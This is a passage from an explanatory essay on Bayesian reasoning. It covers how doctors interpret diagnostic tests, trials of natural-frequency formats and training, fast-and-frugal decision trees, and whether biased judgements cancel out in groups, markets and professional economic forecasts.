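One Bayesian habit, revising estimates, remained rare. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and Mellers and colleagues encouraged people to revise their forecasts as often as they wished, but in the first year people who worked alone averaged only 1.3 forecasts per question. Many never changed their first estimate, and this showed in their most confident predictions. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made early in a question's life and about 90% of the time when made near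 its end. Training reduced overconfidence but did not remove it.

A forecaster can do everything right and still do badly on a single question. In September 2011 the volunteers forecast whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

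## What happens when doctors are taught it?

Doctors and medical students solve many more written problems after an hour's lesson in Bayesian reasoning than before it. How long the improvement lasts is less certain, because few researchers tested them again. In one trial that included a later test, most of the gain had gone after a month. The teaching studies described below recorded only answers to problems, not whether trained doctors ordered different tests, chose different treatments or had healthier patients.

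### Doctors without training

Much of what people repeat about doctors and Bayes' rule goes back to two small surveys. In the 1978 survey at Harvard Medical School, by Ward Casscells and colleagues, only 18% of students and staff gave the expected answer of 2%. The question gave how common the disease was and how often healthy people test positive, but not how many ill people the test detects. The answer is 2% only if the test detects all of them. The most common answer, 95%, would still be wrong with a less sensitive test, because the correct figure would then be below 2%. In a study published in 2014, Arjun Manrai and colleagues put nearly the same question to 61 students and doctors at a Boston hospital. This time 23% got it right, and 95% was still the most common answer.

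In Eddy's survey, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of breast cancer about ten times too high, but the survey is not well documented. Gigerenzer, in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, calls it informal, and Eddy mentions the result only briefly in a long chapter about mammograms. The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many doctors make the mistake, though doctors do make it. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested German doctors more systematically, the answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and 90% was the most common.

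Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) give a better overview in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*. They searched for every study published up to September 2013 and found 22 in which health professionals or students had to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test. In the 13 studies that reported how many people got the right answer, the share ranged from none to 61%. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In one study, 56% of the doctors thought disease was more likely after a negative test than before it.

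The doctors knew the vocabulary better than they could use it. Between 76% and 88% could pick out the correct definition of sensitivity from a list or a research report. But when researchers asked 50 general practitioners whether they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, 13 said they did, and in interviews only one of them could define any of the terms. Doctors given likelihood ratios made better estimates in three studies and worse ones in three others.

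Whiting and colleagues could not assess how biased the studies were, because no accepted tool exists for studies of this kind. Most of the examples also involved rare diseases or tests too weak to settle the diagnosis. These are the cases in which someone who trusts the test too much will overestimate the chance of disease, so the review provides less evidence about how doctors judge a common illness.

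Seniority does not seem to help. Two of the studies in the review, including the Harvard one, found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors, and another found no effect of age. In a fourth, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Research experience did improve doctors' estimates in two studies. Doctors may learn so little from years of practice because they often find out late, or never, whether a positive test was correct.

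All these problems supplied the base rate. In 2021 Daniel Morgan and colleagues published a survey in which 553 American practitioners, most of them doctors, had to estimate it themselves. The practitioners read descriptions of patients and judged how likely the disease was before and after a common test. The table compares their median answers after a positive result with the range that the medical evidence supports. It also gives the likelihood ratio implied by their estimates before and after the test.

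| Disease and test | Estimate after a positive test | Evidence | Implied likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 95% | 46–65% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 50% | 3–9% | 44 | 13–33 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 70% | 2–11% | 21 | 2–2.7 |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 80% | 0–8.3% | 9 | 9 |

The practitioners were too confident in three of the tests, and far too confident in the exercise test. For the urine culture, they changed their estimates by the right amount but were still wrong by more than 70 percentage points because their starting estimates were too high. Their median estimate before the culture was 20%, while the chance of infection, based on the evidence, was 1% or less. A doctor who began at 20% and applied Bayes' rule perfectly would arrive at 69%. A course that teaches people to combine given numbers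 would not correct this error.

### Changing the question

One remedy is to present the information differently rather than teach the doctors. In 1998 Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems each, two in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. Without any instruction, the physicians gave the Bayesian answer to 10% of the problems in probabilities and 46% of those in natural frequencies.

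One of the problems involved a screening test for hidden blood in the stool. Of the people screened, 0.3% have colon cancer. The test is positive for 50% of those with cancer and 3% of those without. Among 10,000 people, the test gives 15 true positives and about 299 false ones, so roughly one positive result in 20 means cancer. According to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, only one of the 24 physicians who saw the percentages came close to this answer, and their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Of the 24 who saw counts instead, 16 found it. The effect on this problem was much larger than the average across all four problems, so quoting it alone would overstate the benefit of using counts.

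Other researchers have found the same with other doctors. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, in *Knowing Your Chances*, describe a 2006 study from Liverpool about a prenatal test for Down syndrome. One of 21 obstetricians correctly worked out what a positive result meant when given probabilities, compared with 13 of 20 given natural frequencies. In a randomised trial that Whiting and colleagues include, 23% of answers were correct with probabilities and 48% with natural frequencies. Adding a picture raised these figures to 68% and 73%, so probabilities with a picture worked better than frequencies without one.

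Doctors also have little time. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, gave 111 medical students four problems, about HIV, breast cancer, rubella and a chromosomal disorder, and recorded how long they took. Each student saw each problem in a different form and could use a calculator. The trees came with the numbers already written in.

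| Form of the problem | Correct | Median time, all answers | Median time, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in text | 6% | 4 min 36 s | 9 min 59 s |
| Tree with probabilities | 22% | 5 min 0 s | 5 min 47 s |
| Natural frequencies in text | 42% | 4 min 36 s | 4 min 13 s |
| Tree with natural frequencies | 60% | 2 min 56 s | 2 min 55 s |

The tree with natural frequencies was the best form for both accuracy and speed. The ten-minute figure for a correct answer from probabilities in text is unreliable, because it comes from only about seven people (6% of 111 students). Over all answers, right and wrong, students spent exactly as long on the text with probabilities as on the text with frequencies. Many of those given probabilities probably settled for a wrong answer in under ten minutes. Binder and colleagues note that a family doctor has about five minutes for a patient. Three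 minutes on a calculation would take more than half of that, even with the tree already drawn.

This remedy depends on how test manuals, laboratory reports and journal articles present their figures. If they give only a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, the doctor has to convert them.

### Changing the doctor

The best-known attempt to teach doctors the conversion took place at continuing medical education courses. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) says he asked 160 gynaecologists at the start of a session what a positive mammogram means. The base rate was 1%, the sensitivity 90% and the false-positive rate 9%, so a woman who tests positive has a 9% chance of cancer. The doctors chose between four answers: 81%, nine in ten, one in ten, and 1%. Before the training 21% chose the best answer, one in ten, and afterwards 87% did.

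Later accounts of the training are often unclear. The original report, *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, appeared in 2007, and *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* correctly says that the rise from 21% to 87% followed training. But *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, which Gigerenzer co-wrote, presents 21% as the result for probabilities and 87% as the result for natural frequencies, as if the wording alone had made the difference. In his article on screening tests, Gigerenzer gives the same percentages but describes a one-hour lecture to 150 gynaecologists. Readers who attribute the 87% to wording will expect far too much from a rewritten leaflet, since Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's physicians reached only 46% when just the wording was changed.

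The figures need some caution even as evidence that training works. Guessing among four options would give 25% correct answers, so the gynaecologists began slightly below chance. When they were tested again, they had just been taught this kind of problem and may have remembered that the answer was one in ten. The study had no untrained group for comparison and did not test anyone weeks later. It is good evidence that a group of doctors can follow the explanation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Many Medical Students Don’t Understand Statistics* reports a similar success with a broader test of medical statistics. Students averaged 90% after a short course, but they too had taken the same test beforehand.

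In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023), Feufel, Keller and colleagues asked whether doctors who have learned to convert figures into frequencies still benefit from being given frequencies. They tested 577 medical students in Berlin just before and after an hour's class. The teacher spent ten minutes explaining Bayes' rule and frequency trees. The students then worked in groups of four for half an hour on real medical tests and discussed their results for the last twenty minutes.

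The test questions had nothing to do with medicine, so they were a fair check of whether students could apply the method elsewhere. One question used natural frequencies. Of 1,000 people in a town, 500 sing in a choir, and 100 of those are men. Of the other 500, 300 are men. How likely is a randomly chosen man to sing in the choir? The answer is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The other question used probabilities. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with a probability of 20%, and any other mushroom with a probability of 5%. How likely is a poisonous mushroom to be red? The answer is 50%.

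| | Correct before the class | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (mushrooms) | 36% | 64% |
| Natural frequencies (choir) | 68% | 89% |

Students did best when they had both the training and the frequencies. With training alone, they did about as well as with frequencies alone. Feufel and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach the conversion and that test manuals should still state the frequencies.

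The comparison between the formats is rough, because the choir and the mushrooms are different problems and the choir may be easier. The gains after the class are clearer, since the questions were the same both times and only eight of the 577 students did worse on each. But this study had no control group or later test either. Steib's untrained law and medical students gained roughly ten points. If practice added as much in Berlin, the class would still have had a worthwhile effect, though a smaller one than the table shows.

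### Tree or formula?

*Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 231 students at two South Korean medical schools, with a follow-up a month later. Each student watched one of two 15-minute videos, which taught them either to turn probabilities into a tree of natural frequencies or to put them into a formula. All the questions gave probabilities and had four answers to choose from. In questions about positive tests, the wrong answers were common mistakes, such as giving the sensitivity.

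| Average share of correct answers | Before | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency tree | 69% | 87% | 72% |
| Formula | 69% | 86% | 68% |

The two videos worked equally well, but after a month neither group scored significantly better than it had at the start. This is much less hopeful than Gigerenzer's result with gynaecologists, whom nobody tested again. It may slightly understate the lasting benefit, because students took the first two tests under supervision in a computer room and the last one at home, where they may have tried less hard. About a quarter of them never took the last test. There was also no untrained group to show how students would have scored on its questions without a video.

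The comparison was fairer to the formula than in many earlier studies. The formula video began with a two-by-two table of counts to show where the formula's terms come from, so both sets of students learned to think about groups of patients. The students were also unusually good at the start. More than half answered both opening questions correctly, which left them little room to improve.

Among the 94 students who had never had a class on test accuracy, however, those who saw the tree did better after a month, scoring 75% against 59% for those who saw the formula. The tree group also did better on two problems from outside medicine, by 83% to 66%. Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that students who already know one method tend to stick to it, and they recommend teaching the tree early, before students learn the formula. Among students who saw the tree video, 50% of the newcomers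 drew a tree in their rough work, compared with 28% of those with earlier training.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from small groups that were not specified in the trial's original plan. When Kim and colleagues divided the students further, the formula did better, by 85% to 77%, among those who had earlier training and a perfect score at the start. With so many comparisons, one or two will look significant by chance.

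Students might instead learn the skill from cases, as they learn much else in medicine. In 2019 John Brush and colleagues published a randomised trial with 61 medical students in Canada and the United States. One group received an explanation of diagnostic tests and Bayesian revision. Another worked through cases and was told the correct probability after each. A third group got neither. All the students then estimated how likely a disease was after a positive or negative test, and Brush and colleagues compared their answers with those given by Bayes' rule.

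The explanation worked best. Average estimates in that group were 0.4 percentage points from the Bayesian figure, compared with 3.5 points for the students who had practised on cases and 4.3 for those who had done neither. The differences are small, and even the untaught students did surprisingly well, though an average can hide large individual errors in opposite directions. Still, the trial doesn't suggest that practising on cases can replace an explanation, at least in a single short session.

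### What the problems leave out

A written problem states the base rate, but a doctor has to judge it from the patient. The same positive result can mean very different things depending on that rate. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of an HIV test that detects 99.9% of infections and is wrong for one uninfected person in 10,000. Among 10,000 men at low risk, one has the virus and tests positive, and one uninfected man also tests positive, so a positive result means a 50% chance of infection. If 100 of the 10,000 had the virus, there would be about 100 true positives and still one false positive, and the chance would be 99%.

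Many counsellors whom Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested treated a positive HIV result as certain proof of infection. This is nearly right for people at high risk but badly wrong for people at low risk. A counsellor needs to ask about the client's life to learn which group the client is in, because a frequency tree cannot show that. The tree does make it easy to try several base rates and see how much they change the chance that a positive result is correct.

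Doctors also use more than one test. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports an experiment in which 64 advanced medical students in Berlin attempted four harder problems without any instruction. One problem added an ultrasound scan to the mammogram. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 76 of these test positive on both. Of the 9,900 healthy women, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of those also have a positive scan. So 76 of the 114 women with two positive results have cancer, or 67%. The students solved 45% of the four problems when the numbers were given as natural frequencies and 7% when they were given as probabilities.

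The two versions of the ultrasound problem did not contain quite the same information. The version in probabilities gave the rate of positive scans among healthy women as 4%, but readers had to assume that this rate also held for healthy women who had already had a positive mammogram. The version in counts included the figure for that group, with 38 of the 950 women having a positive scan.

In a real clinic the assumption may well be false, since a harmless lump that looks suspicious on one image can look suspicious on another. Suppose 20% of the women with a false alarm on the mammogram also had one on the scan. There would be 190 healthy women with two positive results instead of 38, and the chance of cancer would fall from 67% to 29%. A doctor who used the standard textbook method of multiplying the separate tests' likelihood ratios would be far too confident. Natural frequencies help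 only if someone has counted how many women, with and without cancer, test positive on both.

Above all, a doctor has to do something. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out a simple rule for when to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when

p × benefit to an ill patient > (1 − p) × harm to a healthy one

which means that p has to be greater than harm ÷ (harm + benefit). The same reasoning applies to a biopsy. If finding a cancer is worth 19 times as much as the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1 in 20, or 5%.

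Doctors will send a woman with a positive mammogram for a biopsy whether they believe her chance of cancer is 75% or know it is 8%, since both figures are above their threshold for ordering one. The mistake doesn't change the decision, but it does change what the woman hears while she waits for the result. Months after a false alarm, about half of the women in research cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues still felt considerable anxiety about mammograms and breast cancer, and for one in four it affected their daily mood.

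In other cases the mistake could easily change the treatment. If the practitioners in Morgan's survey acted on an 80% chance of a urinary infection, they would prescribe antibiotics, which a chance of 8% or less might not justify. A better score on a test therefore matters most when the right and wrong probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold for treatment, and researchers have seldom considered this when choosing their problems.

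In 2015 Whiting and colleagues called for research on how the presentation of test accuracy affects the management of disease, especially decisions to start or withhold treatment. The later trials in Berlin, South Korea and North America did not study this. They tested students, who had no patients to treat, and measured either the share of correct answers or how far answers were from the one given by Bayes' rule. The case for teaching medical students to reason this way depends on the reasonable assumption that a doctor who understands a test result will use it better.

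### A few questions instead of a calculation

Older evidence suggests that giving doctors better probabilities can change their decisions, even if they don't learn Bayes' rule. In 1984 Michael Pozen and colleagues published a trial in six New England hospitals, where emergency doctors had to decide which patients with chest pain and similar complaints belonged in the coronary care unit. A formula calculated each patient's chance of having an acute shortage of blood to the heart. When doctors saw this figure, they sent 30% fewer of the patients without the condition to the unit, and did not miss more of those who had it.

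Lee Green and David Mehr found that doctors at a hospital in rural Michigan were sending about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to coronary care. In a study published in 1997, they tested a version of the formula by giving the doctors a card of probabilities to use with a pocket calculator. The doctors' decisions improved and stayed better after the researchers took the card away, so the doctors could not have been relying on the calculation. They seemed to have learned from the card which signs to look at.

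This led to a much simpler aid, which Gigerenzer's group calls a fast-and-frugal tree. Unlike a frequency tree, it contains no numbers. It is a short list of yes-or-no questions, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in a part of the trace called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, an ordinary bed will do.
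3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, send the patient to coronary care, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

Like take-the-best, the tree never weighs one sign against another. A patient with a changed ST segment goes to coronary care whatever the other answers are. On the Michigan records, the tree caught more of the heart attacks than the doctors had and sent fewer patients without one to coronary care. It also did better than the formula.

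The tree resolves some of the difficulties that a course in Bayes' rule does not. It ends in an action and doesn't require the doctor to estimate the base rate. It also stays small, whereas a full frequency tree for ten yes-or-no signs would have 2,048 numbers in its bottom row, as *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* points out, and one for twenty would have more than two million. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer counts much of health care among the large worlds, where he trusts a good heuristic more than a calculation.

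But the base rate still matters. The tree's designer has to decide which questions to ask, in what order, and which answers should end the search. The best choices depend on how common heart attacks are among the patients and how much worse it is to miss one than to fill a bed needlessly. A tree that suits a hospital where one chest-pain patient in six is having a heart attack may send far too many people to coronary care in a clinic where it is one in a hundred, and the doctor using it would have no number from which to tell that something was wrong.

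The Michigan comparison was also small, with fewer than a hundred patients from one hospital, and it tested the tree on past records. Later work supports the general method more than this particular tree. In 2017 Nathaniel Phillips and colleagues used a computer to build fast-and-frugal trees from part of each of ten data sets, including one on heart disease, and tested them on the rest. The trees predicted about as well as regression and more complicated methods, and usually needed only a few questions. These tests also used existing records. Emergency departments now have far more sensitive blood tests for heart damage, which the 1997 tree does not use.

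A doctor with a good decision tree can send the right patients to coronary care without knowing how likely any of them is to be having a heart attack. But the tree doesn't help when a woman with a positive mammogram asks how likely she is to have cancer. To answer her, the doctor has to know, or be able to work out, that among women who test positive, 8 have cancer for every 95 who don't.

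## Do individual errors cancel out across a population?

Individual errors cancel out in a group's average only if they are independent and don't lean in one direction. Base-rate neglect pushes most people who show it the same way on a given question, so averaging doesn't remove the error. Markets can reduce it, but in experiments they have seldom eliminated it.

### Rational expectations

In the 1950s, economists who studied firms' forecasts noticed that firms in the same industry disagreed a good deal, yet their average forecast was as accurate as those from elaborate systems of equations. They also noticed that firms tended to predict smaller changes than actually occurred.

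Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, explained both findings by supposing that the forecasts of firms with the same information scatter around the prediction of the relevant economic theory. He called such expectations rational. A single firm can be badly wrong, and its managers need not do anything that resembles an economist's equations. The claim is that the average forecast contains no error that anyone could have predicted from the information available:

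average of (outcome − forecast) = 0, whatever the information was

This also explains the small predicted changes. Outcomes include surprises, such as bad weather, that a good forecast has to leave out, so good forecasts vary less than outcomes do. These firms avoided the mistake made by the Israeli officers who spread their predictions as widely as the actual marks.

Muth's main argument was that predictable errors in the average forecast give people a chance to profit. Suppose pig farmers expect next year's price to equal this year's. When the price is $10 above normal, they raise too many pigs, and the next price falls to, say, $5 below normal. Their forecast was $15 too high. Anyone who noticed the pattern could profit by raising pigs when the others cut back, or by selling the farmers a better forecast. Those opportunities disappear only when the average forecast matches the theory's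 prediction.

Muth wrote that differences between firms have a negligible effect on the total as long as their errors are not strongly correlated. He also showed how to model firms that give the latest news too much or too little weight, and left open whether such biases mattered in practice. In his model, if half the firms get the news one period late, the average forecast is the same as if every firm had given the news half its proper weight. A biased average can therefore come from people who each use their own information correctly.

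### What averaging removes

Suppose each person's judgement equals the truth plus a bias b, which everyone shares, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of s. If N people's judgements are averaged, the bias stays and the noise shrinks:

expected squared error of the average = b² + s² ÷ N

With b = 5 and s = 20, one person's expected squared error is 25 + 400 = 425, nearly all of it noise. The error is 29 for the average of 100 people's estimates and 25.04 for the average of 10,000. The larger group lowers the error by only about 4 because 25 of the 29 is bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

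People's noise is seldom fully independent, since they read the same news and listen to each other. If the noise of any two people has a correlation of r, the formula becomes

expected squared error of the average = b² + s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ N]

| People averaged | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 425 |
| 100 | 29 | 68.6 |
| 10,000 | 25.04 | 65.04 |

Even this weak correlation limits how much averaging can reduce the error. However many people join, their average is no better than that of ten people with independent noise. Unlike bias, shared noise changes direction from one question to the next, so nobody can tell the two apart on a single question.

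Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein built their 2021 book *Noise* on the same division of error. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%. Most executives had expected about 10%. These errors do not cancel out for the company, because each customer gets one underwriter's price. The company loses the customer if the price is too high and loses money if it is too low. Similarly, a woman with a positive mammogram hears one doctor's estimate, not the average.

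Gigerenzer thinks researchers are too quick to treat errors as systematic, a habit he calls the "bias bias". Noise can easily look like bias near the end of a scale. When the right answer is 8%, a guess can be at most 8 points too low but as much as 92 points too high. If four-fifths of a group of doctors said 8% and the rest picked numbers at random, the group's average would be about 16%, even though nobody had used a misleading heuristic. Someone who relied on that average would still be misled. Random guessing also cannot explain Eddy's survey, in which nearly all the physicians made the same mistake.

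An average answer close to the one Bayes' rule gives is weak evidence that the individuals in a group reason by the rule. In Mozer and colleagues' model, the group's average comes close even though each member remembers only two cases.

### Can a market remove a shared bias?

As Camerer (1990) explains in *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?*, many economists expect markets to remove even a shared bias. A trader who sees that a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which moves the price towards the right value. A few well-informed people with enough money could in principle correct everyone else's errors, so those errors would not need to cancel out.

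*Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?* (Camerer, 1987) reports an early test. Traders bought and sold an asset whose payout depended on which of two bingo cages the experimenter was using. The first cage had a prior probability of 60% and held one red ball for every two black ones, and the second held two red balls for every black one. Traders saw three draws, with the ball put back each time. If the draws produced one red and two black balls, Bayes' rule gives the first cage a probability of 75%. Someone who judges by representativeness will put the probability higher, because the sample matches that cage's proportions exactly, and will overpay for an asset that pays well if the first cage is in use.

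Prices settled near the Bayesian value but deviated slightly in the direction representativeness predicts, and the deviation shrank as traders gained experience. Camerer later reviewed similar experiments in *The Rationality of Prices and Volume in Experimental Markets* and concluded that markets often reduce individual errors without eliminating them.

In *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?*, Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000) compared bingo cages, a simple device for traders to think about, with a story that had the same structure. People neglected the base rate in both versions, but more with the story. With the story, prices followed the traders who valued the asset most, so the price was far from the Bayesian one if those traders had neglected the base rate. With the cages, prices came close to the biased value only when most traders were biased.

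If the traders who value an asset most set its price, a bias can distort some prices and not others. In the cab problem, suppose one asset pays $1 if the cab was Green and another pays $1 if it was Blue. A trader who ignores the base rate values them at 80 and 20 cents, and a Bayesian values them at 41 and 59. The Green asset then sells for 80 cents, which is far too high, and the Blue one sells for 59, which is correct.

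Together the two assets would cost $1.39, though exactly one of them will pay $1. A trader who could sell both without owning them would make a certain profit of 39 cents a pair, and such sales would push the prices down. So how well a market can correct the error depends partly on whether its rules let people bet against a price. Gigerenzer cites related evidence from experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The inconsistency and the losses it caused largely disappeared when other traders could exploit it or when people saw how much they were losing.

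Real bettors have sometimes forecast well despite their biases. The Iowa Political Stock Market let people trade on the 1988 American presidential election. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) found in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* that it forecast the result better than opinion polls did, although its traders were substantially biased on average. They argue that the marginal traders, whose offers set the price, differed from the average trader, and that enough of them were free of bias. This is plausible, but one election is a small test of a market's accuracy.

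Markets also have to combine what different people know, and the evidence that they do has become weaker. In a well-known 1988 experiment, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder gave each trader a clue that ruled out one of three possible outcomes. No trader could identify the outcome alone, but the clues together did, and in some of the markets prices moved to the level they would have reached if everyone had known it. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020) reports a failed direct replication and concludes that rational expectations probably describes such markets less well than a simpler model in which traders act on their own clues and learn nothing from the price.

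### Do people who are wrong hold back?

In most laboratory studies everyone has to answer, but elsewhere people who doubt their own judgement can stay out of a market or keep quiet in a meeting. If those who are wrong tend to hold back, the group's result will be better than the average member's judgement.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested this with 15 problems, one of them adapted from the cab problem, and more than 2,000 people. After each problem, most participants joined a group of ten. Some groups bet on whether their own answers were right. Others held an auction for a bonus that paid out only if the winner's answer was right, and a third set voted on a joint answer. Everyone could put in anything from 0 to 100 points or votes. In the betting groups, the price of the right answer was simply its share of the money:

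price = points bet by people who were right ÷ all points bet

Over all 15 problems, people who were right bet 65 points on average and people who were wrong bet 47. In a group where three of ten people are right, bets of that size raise the weight of the right answer from 30% to 37%, which is a small improvement.

It also varied greatly between problems. Errors about compound interest became much less influential in all three kinds of group, but base-rate neglect barely changed. In a bidding problem where people tend to offer too much for a company, the groups did slightly worse than their members, because the people who were wrong put in more.

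The difference depended on how closely confidence tracked accuracy. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.13, in a problem about regression to the mean, to 0.39, in one about coin tosses, and it predicted very well which errors the groups would filter out. Overconfidence itself mattered little. People were overconfident on all 15 problems, but adding the same amount to every bid in an auction doesn't change who wins.

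Enke and colleagues suspect that people are least aware of their errors when a problem has one tempting wrong answer. They could check this on only nine problems and call the result tentative, but it fits Esponda's experiment, in which many students trusted a wrong first answer. When 38 experts, most of them behavioural or experimental economists, predicted Enke and colleagues' results, they overestimated how closely people's confidence would follow their accuracy and how much error the auctions would remove.

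The experiment isolates one mechanism, because each person made a single choice per problem and had no chance to learn from results, trade against a wrong price or lose money and drop out. It also scored every answer as right or wrong, so putting the chance of a Green cab at 45% counted the same as putting it at 80%. The results therefore do not show that base-rate neglect would survive in a long-running market, though they undermine the hope that people who neglect base rates will hold back.

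### When a few people move everyone

So far we have assumed that people who are right ignore what others do. In many markets, they would do better to take it into account. A shopkeeper who knows that half her competitors have set their prices too high can charge a bit more herself. Economists call actions strategic complements when people gain by acting like others, and strategic substitutes when they gain by acting differently. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in 1985 that people with mistaken expectations have disproportionately large influence when actions are complements, and disproportionately little when they are substitutes.

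Suppose a share m of the population makes an error of size d. Everyone else knows the right answer but adjusts to the average, moving by a fraction a of its error. Then

average error = m × d ÷ [1 − a × (1 − m)]

A positive a means that people gain by acting alike, and a negative a that they gain by acting differently. If 20% of people are off by 10, the results are as follows:

| | Error of the other 80% | Average error |
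|---|---|---|
| People gain by acting alike (a = 0.8) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Nobody reacts (a = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| People gain by acting differently (a = −0.8) | −1.0 | 1.2 |

In the first row, a fifth of the people are biased, and they produce more than half the error that would result if everyone were. The other four-fifths make no mistake, because their best response to the biased fifth is to follow them part of the way.

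Muth's pig farmers are in the opposite position. When the others raise too many pigs, a farmer who understands this should raise fewer, which brings the total back towards normal. Muth's example therefore came from the kind of market where errors do the least damage. Financial markets may be either kind. Someone who holds a share for its dividends can gain by buying what others undervalue. But someone who plans to sell next month cares about what others will pay then, and may do best to go along with their mistake.

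Tyran and Fehr, in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Participants set prices as firms, knowing in advance that the amount of money would change. The right response was to change prices in proportion. Some participants were slow to do so because they thought in terms of sums of money instead of what the money would buy, or stayed close to the old prices. When firms gained by charging what others charged, prices took a long time to adjust. When firms gained by doing the opposite of what others did, prices adjusted almost at once.

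*Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) surveys such evidence and argues that a little irrationality can have large effects when people gain by acting alike, while a minority of rational people may be enough to produce a rational result when people gain by acting differently from one another. None of this was about Bayes' rule, but the argument does not depend on where the error comes from, so it applies to base-rate neglect as long as some people show it and the rest can guess that they do.

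### What each side needs to be true

The errors that Kahneman and Tversky documented matter in a whole economy only if they are common and people who face the same question err in the same direction. The errors in the cab and mammography problems meet both conditions. But the direction of the error changes with the problem. People make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, so an economist cannot simply assume that people overreact, and has to specify whether they will overreact or underreact to the news in question.

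Gigerenzer's position is easiest to defend if the errors are scattered, or if they disappear when people get the information in a more natural form. Both possibilities have some support. The Konstanz students' answers to the same problem varied widely from one version to another, and in the experimental markets both experience and wording affected prices.

But errors that depend on format are systematic. If every laboratory reports a test's accuracy in percentages, the doctors who read those reports face the same difficulty and tend to err in the same direction. A hospital that averaged a hundred of their estimates would still overestimate the woman's risk. Rewriting the report as counts of patients would improve the estimate more than asking another thousand doctors.

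## Do real forecasts depart systematically from rational expectations?

Real forecasts depart systematically from rational expectations in most of the series that economists have examined. Professional forecasters' revisions help predict their later errors. Individual forecasters usually revise too much in response to new information, while the average of their forecasts usually moves too little. Economists still disagree about the cause, and the evidence that these errors do much harm is indirect.

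### Comparing errors with revisions

In the cab problem, the experimenter knows all the evidence people have seen. Nobody knows everything that a bank's economist had read before forecasting next year's inflation, so it is hard to tell whether she reacted to it too strongly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, got round this by treating the change in a forecast as a measure of the news. They estimated the equation

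outcome − new forecast = constant + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If all forecasters have the same full information and use it properly, the slope b is zero, because nothing they know predicts their error. Suppose the constant is zero and they raise their forecast of economic growth from 2% to 3%. With a slope of 0.5, growth averages 3.5%, so they should have raised the forecast further. With a slope of −0.2, growth averages 2.8%, so they raised it too much.

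Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to average forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey with about 40 anonymous members. For inflation the slope was 1.2, which means that when the average forecast rose by one point, it should have risen by 2.2. The revision was only 45% of the right size. Across 13 economic variables, the slope averaged about 0.7.

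They blamed limited information, not irrationality. If each forecaster has a different and unreliable piece of evidence, each should discount it, and the average forecast will move slowly even though everyone follows Bayes' rule. But if everyone does follow Bayes' rule, a forecaster's own revisions should not predict her errors.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, checked this with the same survey and another of about 40 large financial institutions. They used 22 series of forecasts, some going back to 1968. The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 series. The slope for individual forecasters was negative in 14, and 12 of those results were unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives some examples from the first survey.

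| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP in current prices | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Interest on top-rated company bonds | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |

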